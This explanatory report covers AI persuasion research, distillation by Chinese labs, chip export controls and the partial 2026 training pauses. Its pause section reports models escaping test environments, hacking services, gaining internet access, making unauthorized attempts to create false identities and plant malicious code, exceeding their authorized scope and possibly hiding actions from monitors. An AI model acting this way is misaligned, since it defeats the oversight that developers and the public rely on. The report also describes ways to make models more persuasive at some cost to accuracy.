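Across all the models, ten times as much pretraining compute was associated with a persuasive effect 1.59 points larger. Among models that Hackenburg and colleagues had given identical conversational training, the increase was similar, at 1.83 points. Among models that companies had further trained in their own ways, size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although both are thought to be much larger than GPT-4o.

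The table compares the gains from different changes. The last column shows how much more pretraining compute would produce the same gain, at 1.59 points for each tenfold increase.

| Change | Gain in points | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 | 1.9 times |
| Choosing replies with the reward model, closed models | 0.63 | 2.5 times |
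| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 28 times |
| Choosing replies with the reward model, open models | 2.32 | 29 times |
| OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o, August 2024 to March 2025 | 3.50 | 160 times |

The last row assumes that OpenAI changed only the later training, not the model's size, which the company has not disclosed. The table omits training models to imitate persuasive conversations because it had no detectable effect. Closed models may have gained less from the reward model because their replies vary less.

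Instructing the model to use facts and evidence requires no training, and it worked better than instructing it to tell stories. Two techniques that political campaigners regard well, appealing to a person's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. This is probably because persuasion depended heavily on how many checkable claims the model made. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

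The reward model made the biggest practical difference to Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop. It raised the model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a model estimated to have used about 50 times as much pretraining compute. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was still much more persuasive.

This result is a little less alarming than it looks, because the reward model that chose among the small model's replies was built from GPT-4o, which nobody can run on a laptop. Someone could probably build the reward model from a large open-weight model instead, but the group did not try it. However, the group thinks its procedure could have done better, because the reward model chose only among replies written under the same instruction.

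### The cost in accuracy

The most persuasive settings also produced more false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered accuracy by about 2 points in the open models.

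In the 500 conversations that the group's analysis predicted would be most persuasive, the models made an average of 22 claims each, and 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate. Those conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition.

The falsehoods seem to be a side effect and not the cause of the persuasion. When the group told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model packing in claims eventually runs out of reliable facts and falls back on weaker material.

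This is more worrying because people don't seem to notice. In a later set of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how much participants felt the persuader had made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. A model can therefore leave people worse informed and more confident even if no one trained it to deceive.

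### Debate champions and canvassers

Those later experiments, published as a preprint in June 2026, compared AI with skilled people. In 18,978 text conversations, humans or models tried to persuade 6,923 participants, who were not told which they were talking to. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They had no special training for persuasion and were only instructed to use information.

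The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. Nineteen professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm moved opinions by 6.9 points, and AI moved them 5.9 points more. Members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points.

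Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. It showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters then made about 50% more claims than before, but they were barely more persuasive.

Slowing the AI down worked much better. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come more from volume than from any special insight into people. Debaters might also write more in other settings, because the test didn't let them paste in prepared text or type while waiting for an answer.

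The last experiment measured behavior. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. Participants were giving up real money, but giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than signing up for a monthly payment. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

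### Effects outside the laboratory

Opinions also drifted back. A median of ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the earlier British experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Some of the change lasts, but one conversation long before an election would have little effect.

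Chatbots can persuade voters during a real campaign. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland changed how they intended to vote after talking to a partisan chatbot, as did about one in 25 in the United States. David Rand, a senior author of the research, cautioned that intending to vote a certain way is not the same as doing it. The researchers also recruited participants through online platforms for paid work, so they had agreed to the conversation.

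Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and found very little. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that only 1.7 percent of those it targeted replied. If everyone who replied had moved by 12.9 points, the average shift among all targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points that day and 0.03 points ten months later.

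Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weaker evidence, because an advertisement is not a conversation and polls can be wrong for many reasons. He also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of them reached much of an audience, but the report covers only the operations that OpenAI caught.

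Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is useful for a campaign, but far smaller than one would expect from replacing paid persuaders with software, because the campaign still has to pay to reach voters.

### What a halt to larger models would leave in place

At the measured rate, halting the development of larger models would prevent a gain of about 1.6 points per tenfold increase in compute. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of 2025's frontier models at 10.6 points, so most of the capability already existed. Developers could still increase it through later training, and users could increase it by changing the instructions.

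A year of frontier progress doesn't seem to have made models much more persuasive. The 2026 experiments with several newer models found effects of about 13 points, compared with 11.8 for GPT-4o in March 2025. The experiments used different topics and control groups, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of a jump like the one in hacking.

A broader pause that covered later training would stop companies from making another change like the one to GPT-4o. It would do less to stop small groups, which can download a model, tell it to use facts, and choose its best replies with a reward model that takes little computing power to train. These groups mostly lack data on how people reacted, which researchers can withhold. AISI does not allow the transcripts from the 2026 experiments to be shared, partly because someone could use them to train persuasive models.

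Small groups also lack an audience, and a pause would not affect whether they find one. AI companies already have an audience, since hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week and some of them ask about politics. A company that wanted its chatbot to favor one side could do this with its current models, which would stay in service during a pause.

The case for a pause is stronger when the worry is an AI that escapes human control. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI with aims of its own could sway the people who audit it. Auditors have to read what a model writes, so the difficulty of getting attention protects them much less than it protects voters. No experiment here tested this, and an auditor who expects to be misled may be much harder to persuade than a paid participant. Besides being persuasive, the AI would need to pursue a goal of its own over a long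 period and hide it. Pausing the development of more capable models could delay that, even though persuasive models are already available.

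## Chinese developers following the American frontier

A pause by American companies would delay more capable models worldwide only if developers in other countries slowed down too. Chinese companies are the closest behind, and most of them let anyone download their best models. If part of their speed comes from following American companies, an American pause would slow them as well.

### How far behind they are

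Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score for each model. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but this lag is shorter than the seven-month average for Chinese models in general because that average goes back to 2023. The four-month figure also depends on a lenient test. Because the scores have margins of error, Epoch's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* counts an open model as level with a closed one if there is at least a 5 percent chance that it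 is better. If Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag would be six months.

Release dates can also understate the American lead. If an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equally good one in September, the releases are five months apart but the Chinese company was eight months behind. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the American lead. That figure is one author's judgment, because outsiders rarely know when a company finished a model.

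### What the gap would be without American help

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated how far behind Chinese companies would be if they couldn't copy American models. According to ChinaTalk, the estimate starts from the top American laboratories having about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then used evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that copying through distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap that Epoch measures.

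These figures fit a simple rule in which every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time. Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13 / 4 = 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

The 6.5 months attributed to distillation then equal two doublings, or a fourfold increase. This agrees with 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, which compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

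Both inputs are uncertain. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gives the United States 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14 percent, a ratio of only 5.3. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a ratio of ten, and takes that to be worth one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. Combining these assumptions gives the following leads, in months:

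| American advantage in compute | 3.25 months per doubling | 3.6 months per doubling | 7.2 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 times | 7.8 | 8.7 | 17.4 |
| 10 times | 10.8 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| 16 times | 13.0 | 14.4 | 28.9 |

Chinese models trail American ones by 6.5 months. Subtracting this from the lag they would have without following gives the benefit of following. That benefit is also 6.5 months on IFP's assumptions, but ranges from about one month to almost two years across the table.

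The low end is less plausible, because 5.3 is a ratio between countries and a laboratory can train only on the chips it has. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts Google's share of the world's advanced computing power at about 15 percent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 percent. China could narrow that gap by pooling its chips. If it gathered 10 percent of the world's total in one project, Google would have only 1.5 times as much, and IFP's rule would put Google's lead at about two months. An American pause might give Beijing a reason to pool its chips.

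IFP's result is also a little too neat, because compute and distillation together account for the whole measured gap. That leaves no room for other ways of following or for Chinese companies' own discoveries. ChinaTalk suspects that the full benefit of following is somewhat more than 6.5 months. If so, and if the measured gap is right, Chinese companies would be more than 13 months behind on their own.

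### How a follower learns from the leader

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" to "distillation", because a cyclist who rides close behind another can keep up with much less effort. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is one way of doing this, and it has become more valuable as training has changed. American companies have no stronger model to copy, so they rely on reinforcement learning. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that they now use more than half of their computing power for this and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A company that distills the resulting model avoids much of that computation.

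The benefit of distillation is uneven. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that distillation can bring huge gains in a skill that a company has no process of its own for training, but that most distillation just cleans up and processes existing data. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* warns that another model's outputs can interact badly with what the student model has already learned, and that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning. For such reasons, Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict models.

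Followers can also reproduce breakthroughs that the leader barely explains. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Similarly, several companies built reasoning models soon after o1.

Waiting also makes training tasks cheaper. Leading companies pay extra for the newest practice tasks and datasets, which suppliers often sell more widely a few months later. ChinaTalk gives a hypothetical example of two identical laboratories, one of which waits and buys the same material at a tenth of the price, leaving it money to spend on something else.

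Stealing a model's weights could close the gap much faster, since the thief gets a finished model. But the thief would still need many chips to run it for large numbers of users.

If American companies stopped, these benefits would fade at different speeds. News of further breakthroughs would end immediately. Practice tasks already on sale would keep getting cheaper, and Chinese companies could go on distilling from released models until their own were as good. A pause wouldn't change their supply of chips, which depends on export controls that the United States tightened sharply in November 2026.

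### Bought, smuggled and rented chips

China can't make enough advanced chips because it lacks the best manufacturing machines and the fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies have bought more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the export limits, and smugglers have relabeled restricted chips with an invented brand. But Chinese companies get the most access to American chips by renting servers. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data to rented servers there over the internet could have taken months.

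Under the new American rule, suppliers need a license to provide chips to any foreign data center that rents Chinese companies the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. In its model, each tenth of that rented power that the rule actually stops would put China's frontier computing power a little over a month behind where it would otherwise be at the end of 2028, so stopping half would put it a little over five months behind. The delay in capability would probably be shorter, because followers can make up some of the difference through distillation or theft.

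Enforcement is the largest unknown. The rule exempts computing used only for recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for users, and so far it doesn't cover data centers inside the United States. Even so, Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule by late November and may not appear until 2027, Reuters reported. Lin cites a person familiar with Moonshot in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, who said the gap between the company's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing.

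DeepSeek's next flagship model, V5, may show whether Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's. DeepSeek has been training it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to people familiar with the work cited in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If that succeeds, export controls will limit Chinese training less than these estimates assume.

### The 2026 distillation campaigns

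Anthropic published the most detailed accounts of distillation in 2026. In February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, of using over 24,000 accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that this broke Anthropic's terms of service because the companies wanted to train competing models. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps with little supervision.

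A second report, in September, described a much larger effort, in which five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba collected 151 million of them, mostly aimed at software engineering and long tasks. Alibaba's total is nearly 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its small models on R1's outputs, although not every message is a usable example.

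These are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors, and the company wants Congress to outlaw such campaigns. But there is independent evidence that the practice is common. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which found that distillation from American models had spread from universities into industry. The documents mostly concern small, cheap models, so they are weaker evidence of how much the leading Chinese models depend on distillation. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique.

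American companies have tried to make distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning, look for suspicious patterns of requests, and check the reasoning that customers send back to them. Anthropic also charges for requests that its model identifies as distillation and refuses. It says its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

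Cutting 180 million messages by 90 to 99 percent would still leave between 1.8 million and 18 million, and the larger number exceeds the whole campaign that alarmed Anthropic in February. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new measures. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. According to ChinaTalk, researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically when trained on the reconstructions.

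Hiding the reasoning also protects some skills better than others. It works well for a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number, because the number reveals little about how to find it. But in agentic coding, the customer has to see the model's actions, since many of them happen on the customer's own machine. A Chinese company can record these actions, run tests to see which ones led to working code, and train its own model on the successes. It can then continue training with reinforcement learning, which is a public method. Coding is also the most dangerous skill to leave poorly protected, because it contributes most directly to hacking and to automated AI research.

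### Two ways of slowing down

In December 2026, ChinaTalk used these estimates to examine what would happen to Chinese AI if American companies slowed down. It considered two policies and concluded that the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing than many people assume.

The first policy limits what American companies can put into research, for example by capping their computing power or restricting their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, because each further step in capability takes several times more compute. By IFP's rule, if American laboratories gave up half their computing power, their compute advantage would fall from 16 times to eight, and the lead expected from compute alone would fall by a quarter, from 13 months to 9.75. Chinese companies would also have weaker American models to learn from.

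Under the second policy, companies keep building models at full speed but hold each one back longer for safety testing. Suppose following American models saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies delay every release by an extra six months. Chinese companies then lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between the best American and Chinese models may hardly change, or might even grow.

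ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without first getting China's agreement. Pausing development and withholding models from release would reduce different dangers, though. Withholding them would delay malicious users' access to powerful models, including the Chinese open-weight models that learn from American ones. It would not slow the development of AI that might escape human control, and companies could still use the unreleased models to speed up their research.

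Neither policy is a pause. If a company stops training altogether, its extra chips no longer help it stay ahead. IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of what a full halt would do. If American companies would have reached a capability in 12 months, Chinese companies would normally reach it in 18.5 months, or in 25 months without any American help. If American companies stopped training today, Chinese companies could still learn from today's models, so they would take between 18.5 and 25 months.

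The halt would therefore delay the capability's first appearance anywhere by 6.5 to 13 months, provided it lasted that long. It would delay the Chinese version by at most 6.5 months, and only this delay would affect a small malicious group waiting for a downloadable model. Under the other assumptions in the table, that maximum ranges from about one month to almost two years. American companies would also lose their lead after about 6.5 months, when Chinese models caught up with theirs.

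### How well Chinese companies could do alone

All of this assumes that Chinese companies depend on American ones, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best recent evidence against that. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and within a day of its release in July 2026 it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular leaderboard for front-end web development. The Wire China reports that no Chinese model had topped that leaderboard before. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as performing near the frontier at 40 percent lower cost. Moonshot says the gains came from changes to the model's architecture, not distillation.

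The White House, by contrast, says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and used data taken illicitly from American laboratories, as Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, explains in an interview with CFR. Outsiders can't tell from the model alone which account is right, and both could be partly true. The leaderboard also tests a narrow skill, in a field where Chinese companies have had plenty of American work to copy. Kimi K3 was further behind on hacking tests.

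The evidence of original work is stronger in efficiency research. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to run, and AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says Chinese laboratories lead the world in this kind of research. More than half of the researchers behind R1 had never left China to study or work, according to a Stanford analysis cited by TIME. If the Americans stopped, China would still have people capable of frontier research, but they would have fewer chips to experiment with. ChinaTalk points out that American companies also benefit from Chinese discoveries.

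Chinese developers also follow partly by choice. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that shortages of chips and good data had led some laboratories to distill from Claude instead of building their own systems, "just to be fast". ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has since banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly did so to avoid angering the White House and because he thought copying Claude could close the gap but would make it hard to get ahead.

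If more companies follow ByteDance's example and develop their own methods, an American pause would slow them less. A pause might itself push them to do this by leaving them with nothing new to copy. It would then slow them most at first and less as time went on, which is a reason to expect more delay per month from a short pause than from a long one.

The American crackdown of late 2026 is a partial test, since it has removed some of the benefits of following while the frontier keeps moving. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November that the gap could grow to nine months, from between three and six. It noted that the best American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, compared with 47 for the best Chinese model. But the index had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. The limits on chips and on distillation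 also arrived so close together that nobody can yet separate their effects.

### How large a lead would be enough

In ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, doubts that any measured lead would satisfy people who would accept a slowdown if the United States stayed ahead. Several people in Washington told Qian that tighter export controls and less distillation would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down, but none had a clear answer when asked how large a lead would be enough. Even Amodei, who thinks American companies can slow down by no more than their lead over China, wants that lead to be as large as possible.

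Qian traces this to several beliefs about Chinese advantages that have little to do with how good Chinese models are. One is that China will win because it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses nearly two-thirds of China's electricity, and that no amount of electricity makes up for missing chips. Another is that Chinese researchers are going home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. A third is that China has an advantage in data, but only about 1.1 percent of text on the web is in Chinese, so laboratories in both countries train on much the same material.

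Other beliefs concern how widely people use Chinese AI. For example, some believe that if China is better at using AI in factories, the United States must not give up any of its advantage at the frontier. People can still have this worry whatever the benchmarks show, because it isn't based on them. Qian therefore considers the problem more psychological than technical.

That is probably too dismissive of the officials. Estimates of how much time Chinese companies gain by following American ones range from about a month to almost two years, so a cautious government has a legitimate reason to want some margin. But some officials' behavior supports Qian's view that they aren't basing decisions on the numbers. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that every month mattered. Yet 80,000 Hours points out that he pushed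 to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad while in office.

If Qian is right, the November chip rule won't make an American pause more likely, even if it adds months to the lead. A government that hasn't decided how large a lead it needs can treat every extra month as one it has to keep.

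## The partial pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their own work, though no government ordered a pause. Both companies kept training and releasing other models, so these halts were much narrower than a full pause. They are still useful evidence because most of the stopped work was reinforcement learning, the part of training whose method is public.

### Two weeks in August

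In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In response, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then checked each project before letting it resume.

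OpenAI also said on August 7 that it would slow development of its Astra model until it had the right safeguards, because the model might have reached the company's Critical level for hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this could be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

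OpenAI gave a fuller account on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many Astra projects that had not yet moved to more secure systems. Smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

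OpenAI used the time to cut risky projects off from the internet and extend its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Part of the slowdown therefore continues after the halt, because each supervised run needs more computing power and the company can do fewer runs with the same hardware.

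### Anthropic's changing position

In June, Anthropic argued that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Internet Governance Project (2026). But it wanted well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop together, under rules that others could verify. According to Fudan University's summary, Anthropic reasoned that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its safety aims. In February, Anthropic had weakened its own promise to pause.

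On August 14, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published a 186-page report. The company argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public.

Anthropic's models had caused problems too. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create false identities online and insert malicious code into an open-source project. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, only two involved an OpenAI model, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the actions.

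On August 31, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A company that pauses only some environments can keep training the same model on other practice tasks.

### Eleven days in September

On September 20, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and resumed both on October 1. This pause was shorter than the August halt but broader.

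Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as finding no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", which leaves open whether they could do so with effort.

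OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

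The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. But OpenAI continued the Astra line, and the AI Security Institute later tested a GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Anthropic delays a base model

All these halts affected either training after the base model stage or the release of finished models. Anthropic's next step delayed a base model itself, which is harder for outsiders to replace. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

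Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the lost time. He said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. Lifland estimates that such a delay sets dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, assuming this other research continues.

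Anthropic also began an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety research, and some work, such as developing a better way to monitor agents, could improve both safety and capabilities.

Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only the company's own documents give the original and new dates. But the writer believes that Anthropic did move something, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share-listing prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the meantime, Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

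An earlier act of restraint may have set Anthropic back the most. Amodei wrote in October that the company had withheld Mythos from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This delayed a release but did not stop development.

### When a government stops a model

In June, the US government went further than any of the companies by suspending Claude Fable 5. But the suspension applied only to that model and did not restrict the published training method or base models that had already been downloaded. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out later that summer, and Fable 5 was back in service by August.

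An executive order issued at the start of June also deals with individual models. It requires federal agencies to develop a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Internet Governance Project notes that the program is voluntary and that an earlier proposal would have allowed 90 days. A government could catch a dangerous release this way, but the developer can keep training during the review.

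### What competitors did meanwhile

Competitors kept launching models. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September halt. NDTV, citing a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that ten leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, launched 16 models that month. NDTV itself counted at least 10 to 12 launches by the large American companies over the same period, including variants and updates.

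These numbers are weak evidence about the effect of a pause. Companies usually work on a model for months before launching it, so a September launch couldn't have been a response to something OpenAI did in August. The count also gives a small variant the same weight as a new flagship. If Chinese models trail American ones by four to six months, an American halt in August would start to affect them around the turn of the year. By then the new limits on chips and distillation would also be slowing them.

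The episode shows that a frontier company can stop reinforcement learning at its own sites and restart within weeks. A short halt can also be useful for a limited purpose, since OpenAI found and closed escape routes from its research systems. But neither company was trying to keep a capability from appearing elsewhere, so the halts can't show whether a pause could do that. They were also too short to show whether rivals would slow down without a leader to follow, or whether a company could bear the commercial cost of stopping for a year.

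OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for either. Outsiders don't know when Astra would otherwise have come out, so they can't work out how long the August halt delayed it.

### Who wants to slow down, and on what terms

The word "pacing" spread through "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that began that summer as a petition among employees of the frontier companies. It asked companies and governments to prepare to slow down if they had to, not to stop at once. The AI Daily Brief quotes the letter: "The world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace." Axios reports that the frontier companies also signed it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz describes how the debate over the letter became more alarmed as details of the Hugging Face attack came out.

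On September 12, Amodei (2026) went beyond preparation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Progress since the summer had convinced him that spending more on safety was not enough if capabilities kept advancing at the same speed. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

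Amodei added the condition that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead over China. He also wanted to keep export controls, act against distillation and try to bring China under similar limits. Under his condition, the lead limits the extra time available for safety work, and a company that had used up that time would have to speed up again even if the work was unfinished.

Donald Trump rejected even this limited slowdown, telling AI leaders that "whoever wins AI, wins". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei's reply to this kind of argument, which is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

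Beijing objected to Amodei's terms. Asked about his claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticized "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development. The objection is understandable because Amodei was asking China to accept limits that would preserve an American lead. It also makes Beijing less likely to see an American slowdown as an invitation to slow down too.

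Chinese analysts interviewed by the state-run Global Times saw commercial motives. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, thought the leading companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for others. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies can absorb the cost of audits and testing more easily than newcomers. David Sacks, the former White House AI official, made a similar accusation, calling the proposal "regulatory capture". Amodei published his essay the day after reports of Anthropic's plan to sell shares, which encouraged such suspicions.

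Other evidence counts against the idea that the warnings are only marketing. Some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone them down, and its prospectus said that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the November essay, but Tech Trenches concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. A self-interested company can still be right about a danger, so its motives matter less to whether the warnings are true than to whether others can rely on a pause that only the company can verify.

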